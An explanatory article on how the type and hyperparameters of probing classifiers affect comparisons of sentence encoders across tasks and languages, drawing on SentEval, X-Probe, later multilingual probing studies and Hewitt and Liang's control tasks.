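# How the settings of probing classifiers affect comparisons across tasks and languages

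## What a probe is and which settings must be chosen

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small classifier trained on the internal representations of a neural network to find out what information they contain. A representation is the vector (a list of numbers) that a model computes for a word, a sentence or a stretch of sound. The encoder is the model, or the relevant part of it, that computes the representation. People can't tell from a vector whether a sentence is in the past tense, but a classifier can often learn to do so from labelled examples. If it also succeeds on new examples, the vectors must contain some information about tense.

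In *Probing Classifiers*, a survey of the method and its critics, Belinkov writes that probing probably began with two 2015 studies that trained classifiers on word vectors. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still count probes among the most widely used tools for analysing neural networks. Researchers who build a probe must choose its type, its size and how to train it. These choices affect the score, and the effect may differ between encoders, tasks and languages, so changing the probe may change the result of a comparison.

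### One experiment from start to finish

For example, _What you can cram into a single $&!#* vector_ (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) sets the task of predicting the tense of an English sentence's main verb from the sentence's vector alone. In "She said that the shop opens at nine", the right answer is past, because the main verb is "said", not "opens". The sentences come from a corpus of books, and an automatic parser supplies the labels.

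The researcher starts with an encoder already trained on another task, such as translating English into French, and freezes it so its parameters no longer change. Without freezing, the encoder could learn about tense during the experiment, and the score would no longer describe the original encoder. The researcher then runs every sentence through the encoder, stores the vectors, and trains a classifier on 100,000 of them with their labels. Finally, the classifier predicts the tense of 10,000 sentences not used in training. Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct, so 8,780 correct answers make 87.8%.

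Conneau and colleagues also ensured that no main-verb form occurs in both the training and the test sentences, so a probe cannot improve its test score by memorizing that "said" goes with "past".

Belinkov puts the procedure formally. Let f be the original model, trained on a dataset D_O, and let f_l(x) be the representation that it computes for an input x at layer l, a layer being one of the successive stages of computation in the network. The probe g maps f_l(x) to a predicted property, here the tense, and the researcher trains and tests g on a second dataset, D_P. The result is a performance score:

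PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P)

All four items in the brackets affect the number. People usually report it as a fact about f, the model under study, but the researcher chooses g and D_P.

A high score shows only that a classifier can decode tense from the vector. Both surveys stress that it does not show that the original model uses that information.

### Linear probes and MLP probes

A linear probe has no hidden non-linear layer. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, write it for a representation h as

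ŷ = softmax(Ah + b)

The matrix A has one row of weights for each label. To score a label, the probe multiplies each number in h by the matching weight in that label's row, then adds the products and a constant from b. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. A linear tense probe draws a flat boundary through the space of vectors, with past on one side and present on the other.

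An MLP probe (for multi-layer perceptron) puts one or more hidden layers in between. With one hidden layer, and leaving out the constants, the formula is

ŷ = softmax(W₂ ReLU(W₁h))

and with two it is

ŷ = softmax(W₃ ReLU(W₂ ReLU(W₁h)))

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Some studies, including the one by Conneau and colleagues, use the S-shaped sigmoid function instead. Either function allows the probe's boundary to bend. If the past-tense sentences formed two clusters with the present-tense sentences between them, an MLP probe could separate the two tenses, but a flat boundary could not.

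A probe's capacity is how complicated a mapping it can learn, including how much it can memorise. For a vector of 1,000 numbers and two tenses, a linear probe has 2,002 parameters. An MLP probe with 200 hidden units has 200,602, about two for every training sentence in the tense task. Hewitt and Liang point out that if a representation keeps all the information in its input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from it. Success would then reflect the probe's own learning and reveal little about how the encoder organises information.

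### The settings

Training determines the values in A, or in W₁ and W₂. A hyperparameter is a value that someone must choose before training.

Hidden size, the number of units in a hidden layer, is the most direct control on the capacity of an MLP probe. In the example above, cutting it from 200 units to 50 removes three quarters of the parameters. A linear probe has no hidden layer, but a researcher can limit the rank of A by writing it as the product of two thin matrices. This limit matters mainly for tasks with many labels, because the rank is already small when there are only two, as in the tense example.

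Dropout sets a random share of the numbers to zero at each training step, so the probe cannot rely too heavily on any one of them. Hewitt and Liang apply it to the input of a linear probe. In an MLP probe, they apply it to the input and to the output of each hidden layer.

A weight penalty discourages large weights. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) gives a typical form, in which training minimises

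−(1/N) Σ log p(yᵢ | sᵢ) + α‖w‖²

The first part is small when the probe assigns high probability to the correct label yᵢ of each sentence sᵢ. The second is the sum of the squared weights, multiplied by a strength α. A larger α forces a simpler solution.

The same penalty strength α can constrain a probe only slightly on one encoder and heavily on another. If every number in a representation were ten times as large, the probe could make the same predictions with weights a tenth of the size, and the penalty would be a hundredth as large. One remedy is to standardise the inputs to mean zero and variance one. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for some of its probes before applying a penalty of strength 10.

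The learning rate is the size of the step by which training adjusts the weights. If it is too large, the probe keeps overshooting good solutions, and if it is too small, training may end before the probe reaches one. The stopping rule determines when training ends. By default, Hewitt and Liang halve the learning rate after each pass through the data that does not reduce the error on separate development data to a new low, and stop after four such passes in a row. *Probing and Steering* trains one of its probes for 200 passes with no early stopping. A probe that trains longer has more opportunity to fit accidental features of its training sentences.

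The size of the training set acts as a hyperparameter, though it is seldom listed as one. Hewitt and Liang reason that a general rule should take fewer examples to learn than a long list of memorised cases, so a smaller training set leaves less room for memorising. Probing a language with few annotated sentences is therefore a different experiment from probing English, even if every other setting is identical. Belinkov notes that little research has examined the effect of the probing dataset's size and composition.

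Most probes have hyperparameters that must be chosen. *Probing and Steering* includes an exception, the "mass-mean" probe, which is computed directly from the data with a formula and has no hyperparameters.

### Data splits and grid search

A classifier that memorises its training sentences scores perfectly on them but may fail on others. This is called overfitting, and it is why classifiers are tested on unseen data. A similar problem arises in choosing hyperparameters. If a researcher tries many settings and keeps the one with the best test score, the choice is fitted to the test set, and the score overstates how well the probe does on new data. To avoid this, *Cross-validation*, part of the manual for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, divides the data into three sets. The probe learns its weights on the training set, the researcher compares settings on the validation set (also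 called the development set), and the test set is not used until the end. Conneau and colleagues split the tense sentences into 100,000 for training, 10,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing.

When data are scarce, cross-validation can replace the separate validation set. The researcher splits the training data into k parts and trains the probe k times, each time leaving out a different part to measure performance, then averages the results.

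Grid search is the simplest systematic way to choose hyperparameters. The researcher lists some values for each one, and the program trains a model with every combination and keeps the best, as described in scikit-learn's *Tuning the hyper-parameters of an estimator*. Conneau and colleagues considered hidden sizes of 50, 100 and 200 and dropout rates of 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and also tuned the weight penalty. The sizes and rates alone make nine combinations, and adding four penalty strengths, for example, would make 36. Random search instead samples combinations from given ranges, so the researcher can fix the number of trials in advance.

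Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues (2021), in *Does My Representation Capture X?*, give the number of probes to train as n × m × z × k, for n representations, m tasks, z types of probe and k settings of each type. Twelve layers, ten tasks, two types and 36 settings require 8,640 probes, and five languages would require 43,200. Each probe takes little compute, but with so many to train, it is easy to see why researchers might be tempted to choose one configuration and keep it.

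### Why a score needs a comparison

Belinkov asks whether a hypothetical probe score of 87.8 is high or low. The tense task shows why this is hard to answer. Half the sentences are past and half present, so 87.8% is well above the 50% expected from guessing. But in 95.2% of the test sentences, the tense of the main verb is also the majority tense of the whole sentence, so a probe could score well by detecting the majority tense without identifying the main verb. The labels also contain errors. When one of the researchers checked 200 test sentences by hand, the parser's label was right in 85% of them. That is a rough estimate from a small sample, but it suggests that a probe scoring 87.8% might partly be reproducing the parser's mistakes.

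Researchers interpret a probe's score by comparing it with lower and upper reference points. The lower ones include the score for always guessing the most common label, and the same probe's score on simple word vectors or on an encoder with random weights. The upper ones include human performance and the score of a model trained on the task without the restriction to frozen representations. Researchers also use control tasks, which have random labels, to estimate how much the probe can memorise. Belinkov concludes that even with all of these, absolute claims about the quality of a representation are hard to support, though relative claims are easier to support.

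Probing studies compare encoders (for example, whether a translation model or an autoencoder keeps more information about tense), layers of one encoder, tasks, and languages. Layers are the simplest case, because the sentences, the labels and usually the vector length stay the same, and Barez and colleagues list comparing layers among the appropriate uses of probing. Encoders may differ in vector length, which changes the number of parameters in the probe. Tasks differ in their labels. Tense has two, while another task in the same collection has 1,000, because the probe must identify which of 1,000 words a sentence contains. Across languages, the sentences, the annotation and sometimes the encoder all change. The more things differ between the two sides of a comparison, the less reason there is to expect one probe to suit both equally well.

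### Fixed settings, repeated searches and restricted probes

The statement that a study "used the same probe throughout" can describe quite different policies.

Under a fixed setting, every probe has the same type and the same hyperparameters. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) uses one hidden layer of 128 units, a learning rate of 0.001 and 20 passes through the data for four tasks in English, French and Chinese. This uniformity means that if English scores higher than French, the gap cannot be due to a bigger English probe. Ravishankar, Øvrelid and Velldal (2019), in *Probing Multilingual Sentence Representations With X-Probe*, cite uniformity and a lack of time as their reasons for not using grid search. However, the chosen setting may suit one language better than another.

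A study can instead use per-task tuning, which applies the same search procedure to every task and language but lets it select different settings for each. For example, the English tense probe might end up with 200 hidden units and the French one with 50. The aim is to give each task and language its own best probe, so that a low score does not merely reflect an unsuitable setting. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) tunes linear probes this way, using validation examples in a single language to set the penalty strength for a probe trained on that language.

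Searching for settings still requires choices, such as the number of trials and the range of penalties. In *Shared Doubt* (2026), each search ran 50 trials, with penalties between 0.0001 and 0.3. For one set of questions and the model Llama 3.1 8B, the selected penalties were 0.2861 for the probe on the query and 0.2728 for the probe on the answer, with different learning rates. Both penalties are close to the upper limit, so a search over a wider range might well have selected stronger ones.

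Some probes are deliberately given low capacity, even where a larger probe would score higher, because the less a probe can work out for itself, the more of its success must come from the representation. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, say linear probes are popular because nobody is likely to mistake one for a large network that solves the task unaided. They add that the restriction must be chosen carefully, because two models with identical outputs can store the same information in different coordinates, and a bad choice could make a property look accessible in one model and hidden in the other. Linear probes as a family avoid this problem, because for any linear probe on one model's coordinates there is another that gives the same scores on the other model's.

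Barez and colleagues recommend using the least expressive probe that is adequate for the task, unless there is a good reason to use a larger one. They also warn against concluding from a low score that a property is absent, since the probe may simply be too weak to find it. Even with a restricted probe, researchers must choose between fixing its settings and searching for them. For example, a linear tense probe has a penalty strength, which could be the same for English and French or chosen separately for each.

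## From grid search in English to one fixed classifier in five languages

Conneau and colleagues published ten English probing tasks and used grid search to choose the probe's settings for each one. A year later, Ravishankar and colleagues rebuilt nine of those tasks in five languages, under the name X-Probe, and used one fixed classifier for every task and language. Both approaches are attempts at a fair comparison, but they can produce different rankings of encoders or languages, and different gaps between them.

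### SentEval's common pipeline

The tuned approach goes back to *SentEval*, a toolkit for testing sentence encoders. Conneau and Kiela (2018) complain that every research group evaluated its encoder with its own code, so preprocessing, classifiers and hyperparameters varied from paper to paper. Many of the datasets were so small that minor differences in set-up could change the results considerably. SentEval provides shared tasks and a shared pipeline, in which the user supplies a function that turns sentences into vectors and the toolkit trains and scores the classifiers.

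The pipeline has "fixed standard hyperparameters, apart from those tuned on validation sets", and the exception covers several settings. For a linear probe, SentEval fixes the optimiser, the batch size and the stopping rule, but runs a grid search on validation data for the strength of the weight penalty. For an MLP probe, Conneau and Kiela also tuned the hidden size and the dropout rate. They offer a quicker configuration for researchers who repeatedly test an encoder during training, but warn that it gives slightly worse results.

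Most of SentEval's original tasks are practical ones, such as judging whether a film review is positive. In the TREC task, the classifier sorts questions into six types according to the kind of answer they call for. The method is the same as in probing, with frozen vectors and a small classifier on top, so the results are a direct test of how the classifier affects a comparison. Conneau and Kiela scored two simple kinds of sentence vector, averages of GloVe and of fastText word vectors, with both types of classifier. Here they are beside two much longer vectors, from the encoders SkipThought and InferSent (accuracy in %):

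| Sentence vector | Numbers in vector | Film sentiment | Subjectivity | TREC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, linear | 300 | 80.3 | 91.2 | 83.0 |
| GloVe, MLP | 300 | 82.3 | 92.2 | 85.2 |
| fastText, linear | 300 | 82.3 | 91.8 | 83.4 |
| fastText, MLP | 300 | 84.0 | 92.9 | 85.6 |
| SkipThought | 4,800 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 88.4 |
| InferSent | 4,096 | 84.6 | 92.4 | 88.2 |

On TREC, the MLP raised GloVe from 83.0 to 85.2. Conneau and Kiela saw no such improvement for the two long vectors, so each has only one row. InferSent therefore leads GloVe by 5.2 points if both get a linear classifier, and by about 3.0 if both get an MLP. The order changes in some columns. SkipThought beats fastText on film sentiment when fastText has a linear classifier (82.9 to 82.3) but loses when fastText has an MLP (82.9 to 84.0). InferSent also beats fastText on subjectivity when fastText has a linear classifier and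 loses when fastText has an MLP.

A likely reason is that a linear classifier has more parameters on a longer vector. With six question types, it has 1,806 on a GloVe average and 24,582 on an InferSent vector. In *Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Sentence Embeddings*, Eger, Rücklé and Gurevych (2019) argue that evaluation with logistic regression therefore favours longer vectors. When they trained longer word vectors and averaged them, scores rose, and at equal length some sophisticated encoders had little or no advantage over the averages.

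Vector length does not reliably predict which encoders benefit from an MLP, however. Eger and colleagues also cite an experiment in which the MLP raised the score of one long-vector encoder by 3.4 points and that of InferSent by 2.2, although InferSent gained nothing from an MLP in SentEval's tests. They recommend comparing vectors of equal length and reporting at least one linear and one MLP result.

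### Ten English tasks and two classifiers

Conneau and colleagues released their ten probing tasks through SentEval. All ten have the same split as the tense task, including 100,000 training sentences. The researchers wanted training sets large enough for MLP probes with many parameters, in case the vectors stored some property non-linearly. *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages* (2020) later found that 100,000 was among the least stable training sizes.

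They ran the MLP's grid search separately on each task but do not report which settings worked best, so a reader cannot tell whether different tasks needed very different probes. They also report a full second set of results with logistic regression. The table shows both sets for one of their better encoders, an LSTM (a network that reads a sentence word by word, here in both directions) trained to translate English into French.

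| Task | What the probe predicts | Labels | Linear | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | Which of six length bands the sentence falls in | 6 | 79.3 | 80.1 |
| Word content | Which of 1,000 listed words it contains | 1,000 | 58.3 | none given |
| Tree depth | How many levels its grammatical tree has | 8 | 45.7 | 51.7 |
| Top constituents | The sequence of its largest phrases | 20 | 80.5 | 81.9 |
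| Bigram shift | Whether two neighbouring words have swapped places | 2 | 71.2 | 73.7 |
| Tense | Tense of the main verb | 2 | 87.8 | 89.5 |
| Subject number | Singular or plural subject | 2 | 88.1 | 90.3 |
| Object number | Singular or plural object | 2 | 86.3 | 89.1 |
| Odd man out | Whether a random word has replaced a noun or verb | 2 | 69.9 | 73.2 |
| Coordination inversion | Whether two joined clauses have swapped places | 2 | 71.8 | 75.4 |

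Conneau and colleagues conclude that logistic regression performs nearly as well as the MLP and that a linear probe can extract most of these properties. For this encoder, the MLP beats logistic regression by more than three points only on tree depth, odd man out and coordination inversion, the tasks they think require the subtlest linguistic knowledge.

That is a fair summary of the average, but small differences in gain can still alter a comparison. The same LSTM with random, untrained weights scores 43.1 on tree depth with a linear probe and 46.2 with an MLP, so training on translation appears to add 2.6 points with the linear probe and 5.5 with the MLP. On odd man out, the trained encoder scores 3.1 points below the untrained one with a linear probe, which would suggest that learning to translate destroyed some of the information, but the two are level with an MLP (73.2 and 73.3). For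 a second architecture, a convolutional network, the choice of probe reverses a ranking on tree depth. The version trained on French translation scores higher than the version trained on sentence-pair inference with an MLP (44.6 to 43.2) but lower with a linear probe (36.9 to 38.8).

Word content is the exception in the table because Conneau and colleagues report only logistic regression for it. They found that logistic regression consistently did better than the MLP on this task, and attributed this to the 1,000 labels. Their main results therefore combine MLP scores on nine tasks with linear scores on the tenth. They seem to have lost track of this themselves when discussing an autoencoder (an encoder trained to reproduce its input) that scored only 17.5 on word content. They suggest that it stores the words in a form "not easily readable by our MLP", but according to their appendix, the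 classifier behind that score was linear.

### X-Probe's fixed probe

Ravishankar and colleagues built their datasets from Wikipedia in English, French, German, Spanish and Russian, with splits of the same sizes. They dropped the top-constituents task because Wikipedia's sentence structures were not varied enough, and defined tree depth using a different kind of grammatical tree. Their probe is an MLP with one hidden layer of 150 sigmoid units, trained with the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of 0.001 in batches of 10. They use this probe for all nine tasks, five languages and six encoders, which keeps the classifier uniform and saves considerable time, since these combinations require 270 probes even without a search over settings.

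The six encoders are two recurrent networks (LSTMs), two self-attention networks, and two convolutional networks. The two of each type differ in how they combine the values computed along the sentence into one vector. For example, one LSTM keeps the maximum of each dimension across the sentence, and the other keeps only the last state.

Ravishankar and colleagues first train all six encoders in English on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. To obtain a Russian encoder, they freeze the English one and start a new encoder with random weights. They feed English sentences to the frozen encoder and the Russian translations to the new one, and train the new one to produce vectors close to the frozen encoder's while keeping the vectors of unrelated sentences apart. They then train the probe on this "mapped" encoder's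 vectors for labeled Russian sentences.

For the LSTM that keeps the maximum, the test accuracies were:

| Task | English | German | Spanish | French | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject number | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Object number | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Tense | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Coordination inversion | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
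| Tree depth | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Sentence length | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Word content | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Bigram shift | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Odd man out | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

Scores for subject number fall from 0.73 in English to 0.61 in Russian, and scores for tense fall from 0.82 to 0.76, but scores for sentence length rise from 0.51 to 0.65. The other LSTM and both attention encoders show the same pattern. The convolutional encoders provide little evidence of it either way, since their subject-number scores are close to chance in every language.

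Ravishankar and colleagues single out Russian as the exception among their languages and tentatively attribute this to its word vectors rather than to the probe. Before mapping the sentence encoders, they used bilingual dictionaries to bring each language's word vectors into the same space as the English ones. In earlier work that used the same dictionaries but a different method, translating words by nearest neighbour worked considerably worse between English and Russian than between English and the other three languages. The Russian encoder may therefore have started from word vectors that were less well aligned with English. This fits the sentence-length result reasonably well, because counting words does not require knowing what they mean. It does not explain why Russian should do better than English, and Ravishankar and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot explain how a mapped encoder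 beats the encoder it imitates.

The two studies differ most on English word content. Both tested similar encoders, two-layer LSTMs with max pooling trained on natural language inference, but Conneau and colleagues' scored 87.3% and X-Probe's scored 30%. That gap is about 57 points, while no other task differs by more than about 21. Ravishankar and colleagues also ran their English encoders on the original sentences and found only minor differences, so the change from novels to Wikipedia does not explain the gap.

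The probe may well explain part of the difference. X-Probe's MLP has to distinguish 1,000 words using 150 hidden units, and Conneau and colleagues had already found that MLPs with up to 200 units did worse than logistic regression on this task. But the two groups trained their encoders separately, and Ravishankar and colleagues did not try a linear probe on theirs, so how much of the difference is due to the probe is unknown. X-Probe is therefore not good evidence that these encoders retain less about a sentence's words than about its tree depth.

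### Confounds in the English–Russian comparison

The English scores come from the original encoders and the Russian scores from mapped ones, so a difference between the two columns combines the effect of the language with the effect of mapping. Ravishankar and colleagues acknowledge this. Their stated aim was to find out how mapping affects the information in a sentence vector, not to rank languages.

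Comparing Russian with French removes part of the problem, because both are mapped. Ravishankar and colleagues mapped French twice, once with proceedings of the European Parliament and once with United Nations documents, which they also used for Russian. With the United Nations version, French scores 0.79 on subject number and 0.83 on tense, while Russian scores 0.61 and 0.76. So Russian's low scores on these two tasks do not come from mapping itself or from the choice of parallel texts. On sentence length, Russian scores 0.65 and French 0.62, so most of Russian's lead over English on that task appears to be an effect of mapping.

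The effect of parser quality is harder to remove. An automatic parser supplied the labels for tense, number and tree depth, and parsers are more accurate in some languages than in others. Suppose, with invented figures, that a probe correctly identifies the subject's number in 80% of sentences in both English and Russian. If the parser mislabels 5% of the English test sentences and 15% of the Russian ones, independently of the probe's mistakes, the measured accuracies will be 77% and 71%. Parser errors would cause the entire six-point gap. Conneau and colleagues checked samples of their English labels by hand, but Ravishankar and colleagues report no such check for their five languages.

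Finally, X-Probe has no tuned scores to compare with the fixed ones. Without them, readers cannot measure how well the 150-unit probe suited each language, but they can work out how poorly it would have to suit one of them to produce the observed gaps.

### Tuning shortfalls

For a given task and encoder, let T₁ be the accuracy in the first language with the best setting for that language, and F₁ the accuracy with the fixed setting. The difference is the tuning shortfall, s₁ = T₁ − F₁. Define T₂, F₂ and s₂ in the same way for the second language. Since F₁ = T₁ − s₁ and F₂ = T₂ − s₂, subtracting one from the other gives

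F₁ − F₂ = (T₁ − T₂) − (s₁ − s₂)

In words, the fixed gap equals the tuned gap minus the difference in tuning shortfalls.

Suppose language A scores 90 and language B scores 88 with tuned probes, but they score 89 and 83 with the fixed probe. The shortfalls are 1 and 5, so the fixed gap is 2 − (1 − 5) = 6. A's lead has tripled because the fixed setting happened to suit A better than B.

In a second invented example, the tuned scores are 92 for A and 88 for B, and the fixed probe scores 86 in both languages. The shortfalls are 6 and 2, so the fixed gap is 4 − (6 − 2) = 0. The researcher would report that the encoder works equally well for both languages and would miss a four-point difference. If A's shortfall had been 7, B would have scored higher with the fixed probe.

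A fixed probe's shortfalls distort comparisons between languages only if they differ in size. A probe that loses ten points in every language preserves every gap, while one that loses nothing in English and four points in Russian adds four points to English's lead. Giving every language the same probe therefore doesn't ensure a fair comparison, because equal settings can produce unequal shortfalls. There is reason to expect the bias to favor English, since a researcher who chooses a configuration because it worked well in English has kept the English shortfall small and done nothing about the others.

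The identity also shows which of X-Probe's results are fragile. Settings alone could explain the 12-point gap in subject number only if the Russian shortfall exceeded the English one by 12 points. For the tense gap, the shortfalls would have to differ by 6 points. For sentence length, the English shortfall would have to exceed the Russian one by 14 points.

The two sets of results from Conneau and colleagues give a rough idea of how large X-Probe's shortfalls could be. Across their 24 combinations of architecture and training, changing from a linear probe to a tuned MLP added at most 3.9 points on subject number, 4.3 on tense and 8.6 on sentence length. If X-Probe's shortfalls were of that order, settings alone could not explain the Russian deficit in subject number and would not quite explain the one in tense, but they could still change the sizes of both gaps considerably. The bound is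 loose because those figures are for English only and compare a linear probe with a tuned MLP, whereas X-Probe's shortfalls would be between one MLP and a better one. A learning rate that suited Russian vectors badly could lower scores by more. An unlucky setting could easily produce the many differences of one to three points between languages in the table.

### Why the tuned gap is not the truth either

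The identity treats the tuned gap as the reference, but the "best setting" is only the best of those the researcher tried, so a grid search may not reveal the real difference between two languages. *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* (2021) gives an example from language modelling. It compares two optimisers, Nesterov and Heavy Ball, on the same network, with ten runs for each optimiser and grid. Nesterov did better when the grid of learning rates was 1, 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 40, but Heavy Ball did better when it was 10, 20, 30 and 40. All four values in the second grid are also in the first, so dropping five of the nine options reversed the conclusion.

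The same could happen with languages instead of optimisers. If the best penalty lay outside the grid for Russian but inside it for English, the "tuned" gap would include a hidden shortfall for Russian. A shortfall can even be negative if the grid leaves out the fixed setting. For example, X-Probe's 150 units might do better on some task than the 50, 100 and 200 that Conneau and colleagues tried.

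A search also selects the probe that scores highest on validation data, and that probe may have learned much of the task itself and rely less on how the encoder organises the information. Tuning also doesn't correct for mislabelled sentences or mapped encoders. These affect T₁ and T₂ as much as F₁ and F₂, so the identity doesn't separate out their effects. Reporting both gaps is therefore more useful than relying on either alone. If they agree, the conclusion doesn't depend on whether the settings were fixed or tuned, and if they differ, the identity shows how much the fixed settings contributed, relative to the grid.

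### The follow-up with pretrained encoders

In *Multilingual Probing of Deep Pre-Trained Contextual Encoders* (2019), Ravishankar, Gökırmak and colleagues from the same group probed much larger encoders. They added Turkish and Finnish, for a total of six languages besides English. They tested ELMo, a recurrent model trained separately for each language, and two kinds of multilingual transformer (a network based on self-attention), BERT and XLM. They again used a fixed probe, but a smaller one, with 50 sigmoid units instead of 150. They trained it in batches of 32 for at most 10 passes through the data, with early stopping.

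This time they defend the fixed setting at more length. They accept the criticism that a probe's architecture affects its score, but reply that they are interested only in relative results. They use a small probe with constant hyperparameters to keep the classifier's "lens" as consistent as possible. This defence works if the shortfalls are equal across languages and encoders, which they did not test.

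This doubt again applies most to the word content result. The transformers scored close to 0 on this task in every language, while ELMo did clearly better. Ravishankar and colleagues infer that recurrent networks retain low-level information better than self-attention does. But the probe now had only 50 hidden units to distinguish 1,000 labels. ELMo's scores show that such a probe can learn something about the task, but ELMo also had an easier form of input. Its sentence vector was an average over all the words, whereas BERT's was the single vector at the start of the sequence. Averaged word vectors work well for this task. In the English study by Conneau and colleagues, averaged fastText vectors reached 91.6% with logistic regression. The near-zero scores could therefore be due to the architecture, the choice of vector, the narrow probe or some mixture of these.

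Averaged over tasks, Russian and Turkish had the lowest scores. Russian did badly again even though these encoders had not gone through X-Probe's mapping. Poorly aligned word vectors cannot explain the result for ELMo, which learned each language separately. Turkish had less probing data and a less reliable Wikipedia, but Finnish was also short of sentences and did not suffer in the same way. The group found the Russian result hard to explain.

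For subject and object number, they suggest a linguistic cause. French and Spanish mark the plural on articles as well as verbs, so the sentence contains more evidence of number, while Russian has no articles. This would also fit X-Probe, where French and Spanish had the highest scores on both tasks. But the two studies used the same parser and source of text, and both used fixed settings, so their agreement on Russian is weaker support than two independent results would be. The group acknowledges that parsing accuracy differs between languages and says the datasets were too large for the annotation to be checked by hand.

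### Fixed settings after X-Probe

Later work turned the fixed setting into a principle. *Universal and Independent* (2022), which presents a probing framework for all the languages in the Universal Dependencies collection of annotated texts, credits Conneau and Kiela with requiring a fixed pipeline with standard hyperparameters. It omits SentEval's exception for hyperparameters tuned on validation data. The paper justifies the fixed set-up on grounds of reproducibility and lists X-Probe among the experiments it should make repeatable. Reproducibility is a real advantage, but a repeatable experiment can still consistently favour one language.

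Recent papers that use the English tasks mostly fix the probe settings too, but they choose different ones. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) trains linear probes on every layer of its language models for 15 passes at a learning rate of 0.005. *Know Yourself and Know Your Neighbour* (2026) compares its own encoder with several others using an MLP with 100 ReLU units on each task, and reports an average that excludes the word content task. Both comparisons are in English, but the identity applies to layers and encoders as well as languages. Differences between these results and those of Conneau and colleagues could come from the encoders or from the probes.

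One way to make a fixed probe safer is to compare each language only with itself. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* does this with the fixed 128-unit probe described earlier, setting about 1% of a model's parameters to zero and probing before and after. Scores fell in English, French and Chinese on all four tasks, most sharply on top constituents and coordination inversion. If the fixed probe lowers French scores by three points both before and after the damage, the measured fall is still correct. But the probe's error may change after the damage. In one of the models, the damage also moved the three languages' vectors closer together until their clusters partly overlapped, and a probe with a fixed learning rate and number of passes may perform worse on vectors packed so closely. Some of the measured loss could then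 be information that is still present and that a retuned probe would recover.

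## Control tasks: how much of a score comes from the probe itself

The probe that scores highest in a grid search may do so partly by memorising the labels of individual words. Hewitt and Liang devised control tasks to measure how easily a probe can do this. A control task uses the same input vectors and label set as the real task but assigns a label to each word at random, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which label goes with which word.

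### Building a control task

Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe gives each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. The control task depends on the difference between word types and tokens. "The dog saw the cat" has five tokens but four types, because "the" occurs twice.

Hewitt and Liang draw one random tag for each word type and give it to every token of that type. "Dog" might be tagged as a past-tense verb in every sentence, and "the" as a plural noun. They draw the tags in proportion to their real frequencies. Then they train another probe of the same type, with the same settings, on the random tags.

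No rule of grammar connects "dog" with its random tag. The probe has to identify the word from its vector and store the tag that goes with it. If a test word never occurred in the training data, the probe can only guess. So if a share c of the test tokens belong to types that occur in training, and a guess is right with probability g, the highest control accuracy to expect is

c + (1 − c)g

For example, the ceiling is 95.5% when c = 0.95 and g = 0.1. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

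### Equal accuracy, unequal selectivity

Hewitt and Liang ran their main experiments on the first layer of ELMo, with 39,832 training sentences. By default, their MLP probes had 1,000 units per hidden layer, and no probe had dropout or a weight penalty. The linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. The MLP with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The hidden layer added 0.1 points of tagging accuracy and 21.6 points of control accuracy, so the gain in tagging may come from the probe's greater capacity rather than from what ELMo encodes.

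Selectivity measures how much a probe could have memorised, not how much of its tagging score it earned that way. Many English words nearly always take the same tag, and a probe can get such a word right by memorising it, by reading its grammatical category from the vector, or both. The linear probe's selectivity of 26.0 is therefore not the part of its score that comes from ELMo.

### Five ways to limit capacity

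Hewitt and Liang then tried to make each probe more selective without losing accuracy. They varied the hidden size or rank, dropout, the number of training sentences, the weight penalty and the number of training steps. These are some of the tagging results, in %:

| Probe | Settings | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear | Dropout 0.4 | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
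| Linear | Rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | Default | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | Dropout 0.4 | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | Default | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | Dropout 0.4 | 97.4 | 94.1 | 3.4 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | 10 units | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

Dropout was the most popular way to restrict probes at the time, but it made both MLPs slightly less selective, and no rate between 0.2 and 0.8 reliably improved selectivity. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 removed about 99% of the weights. Tagging accuracy fell by 0.1 points, while selectivity rose from 4.5 to 16.6. (The table's caption gives 10 units for these MLPs, but a sentence in the text gives 45.) Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity, as expected. A weight penalty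 helped only at the right strength, and early stopping made little difference to tagging.

The nine probes' tagging accuracies are within half a point of each other, while their control accuracies range from 64.0% to 94.1%. A grid search on tagging accuracy would choose the one-layer MLP with dropout (97.5%), which is among the least selective.

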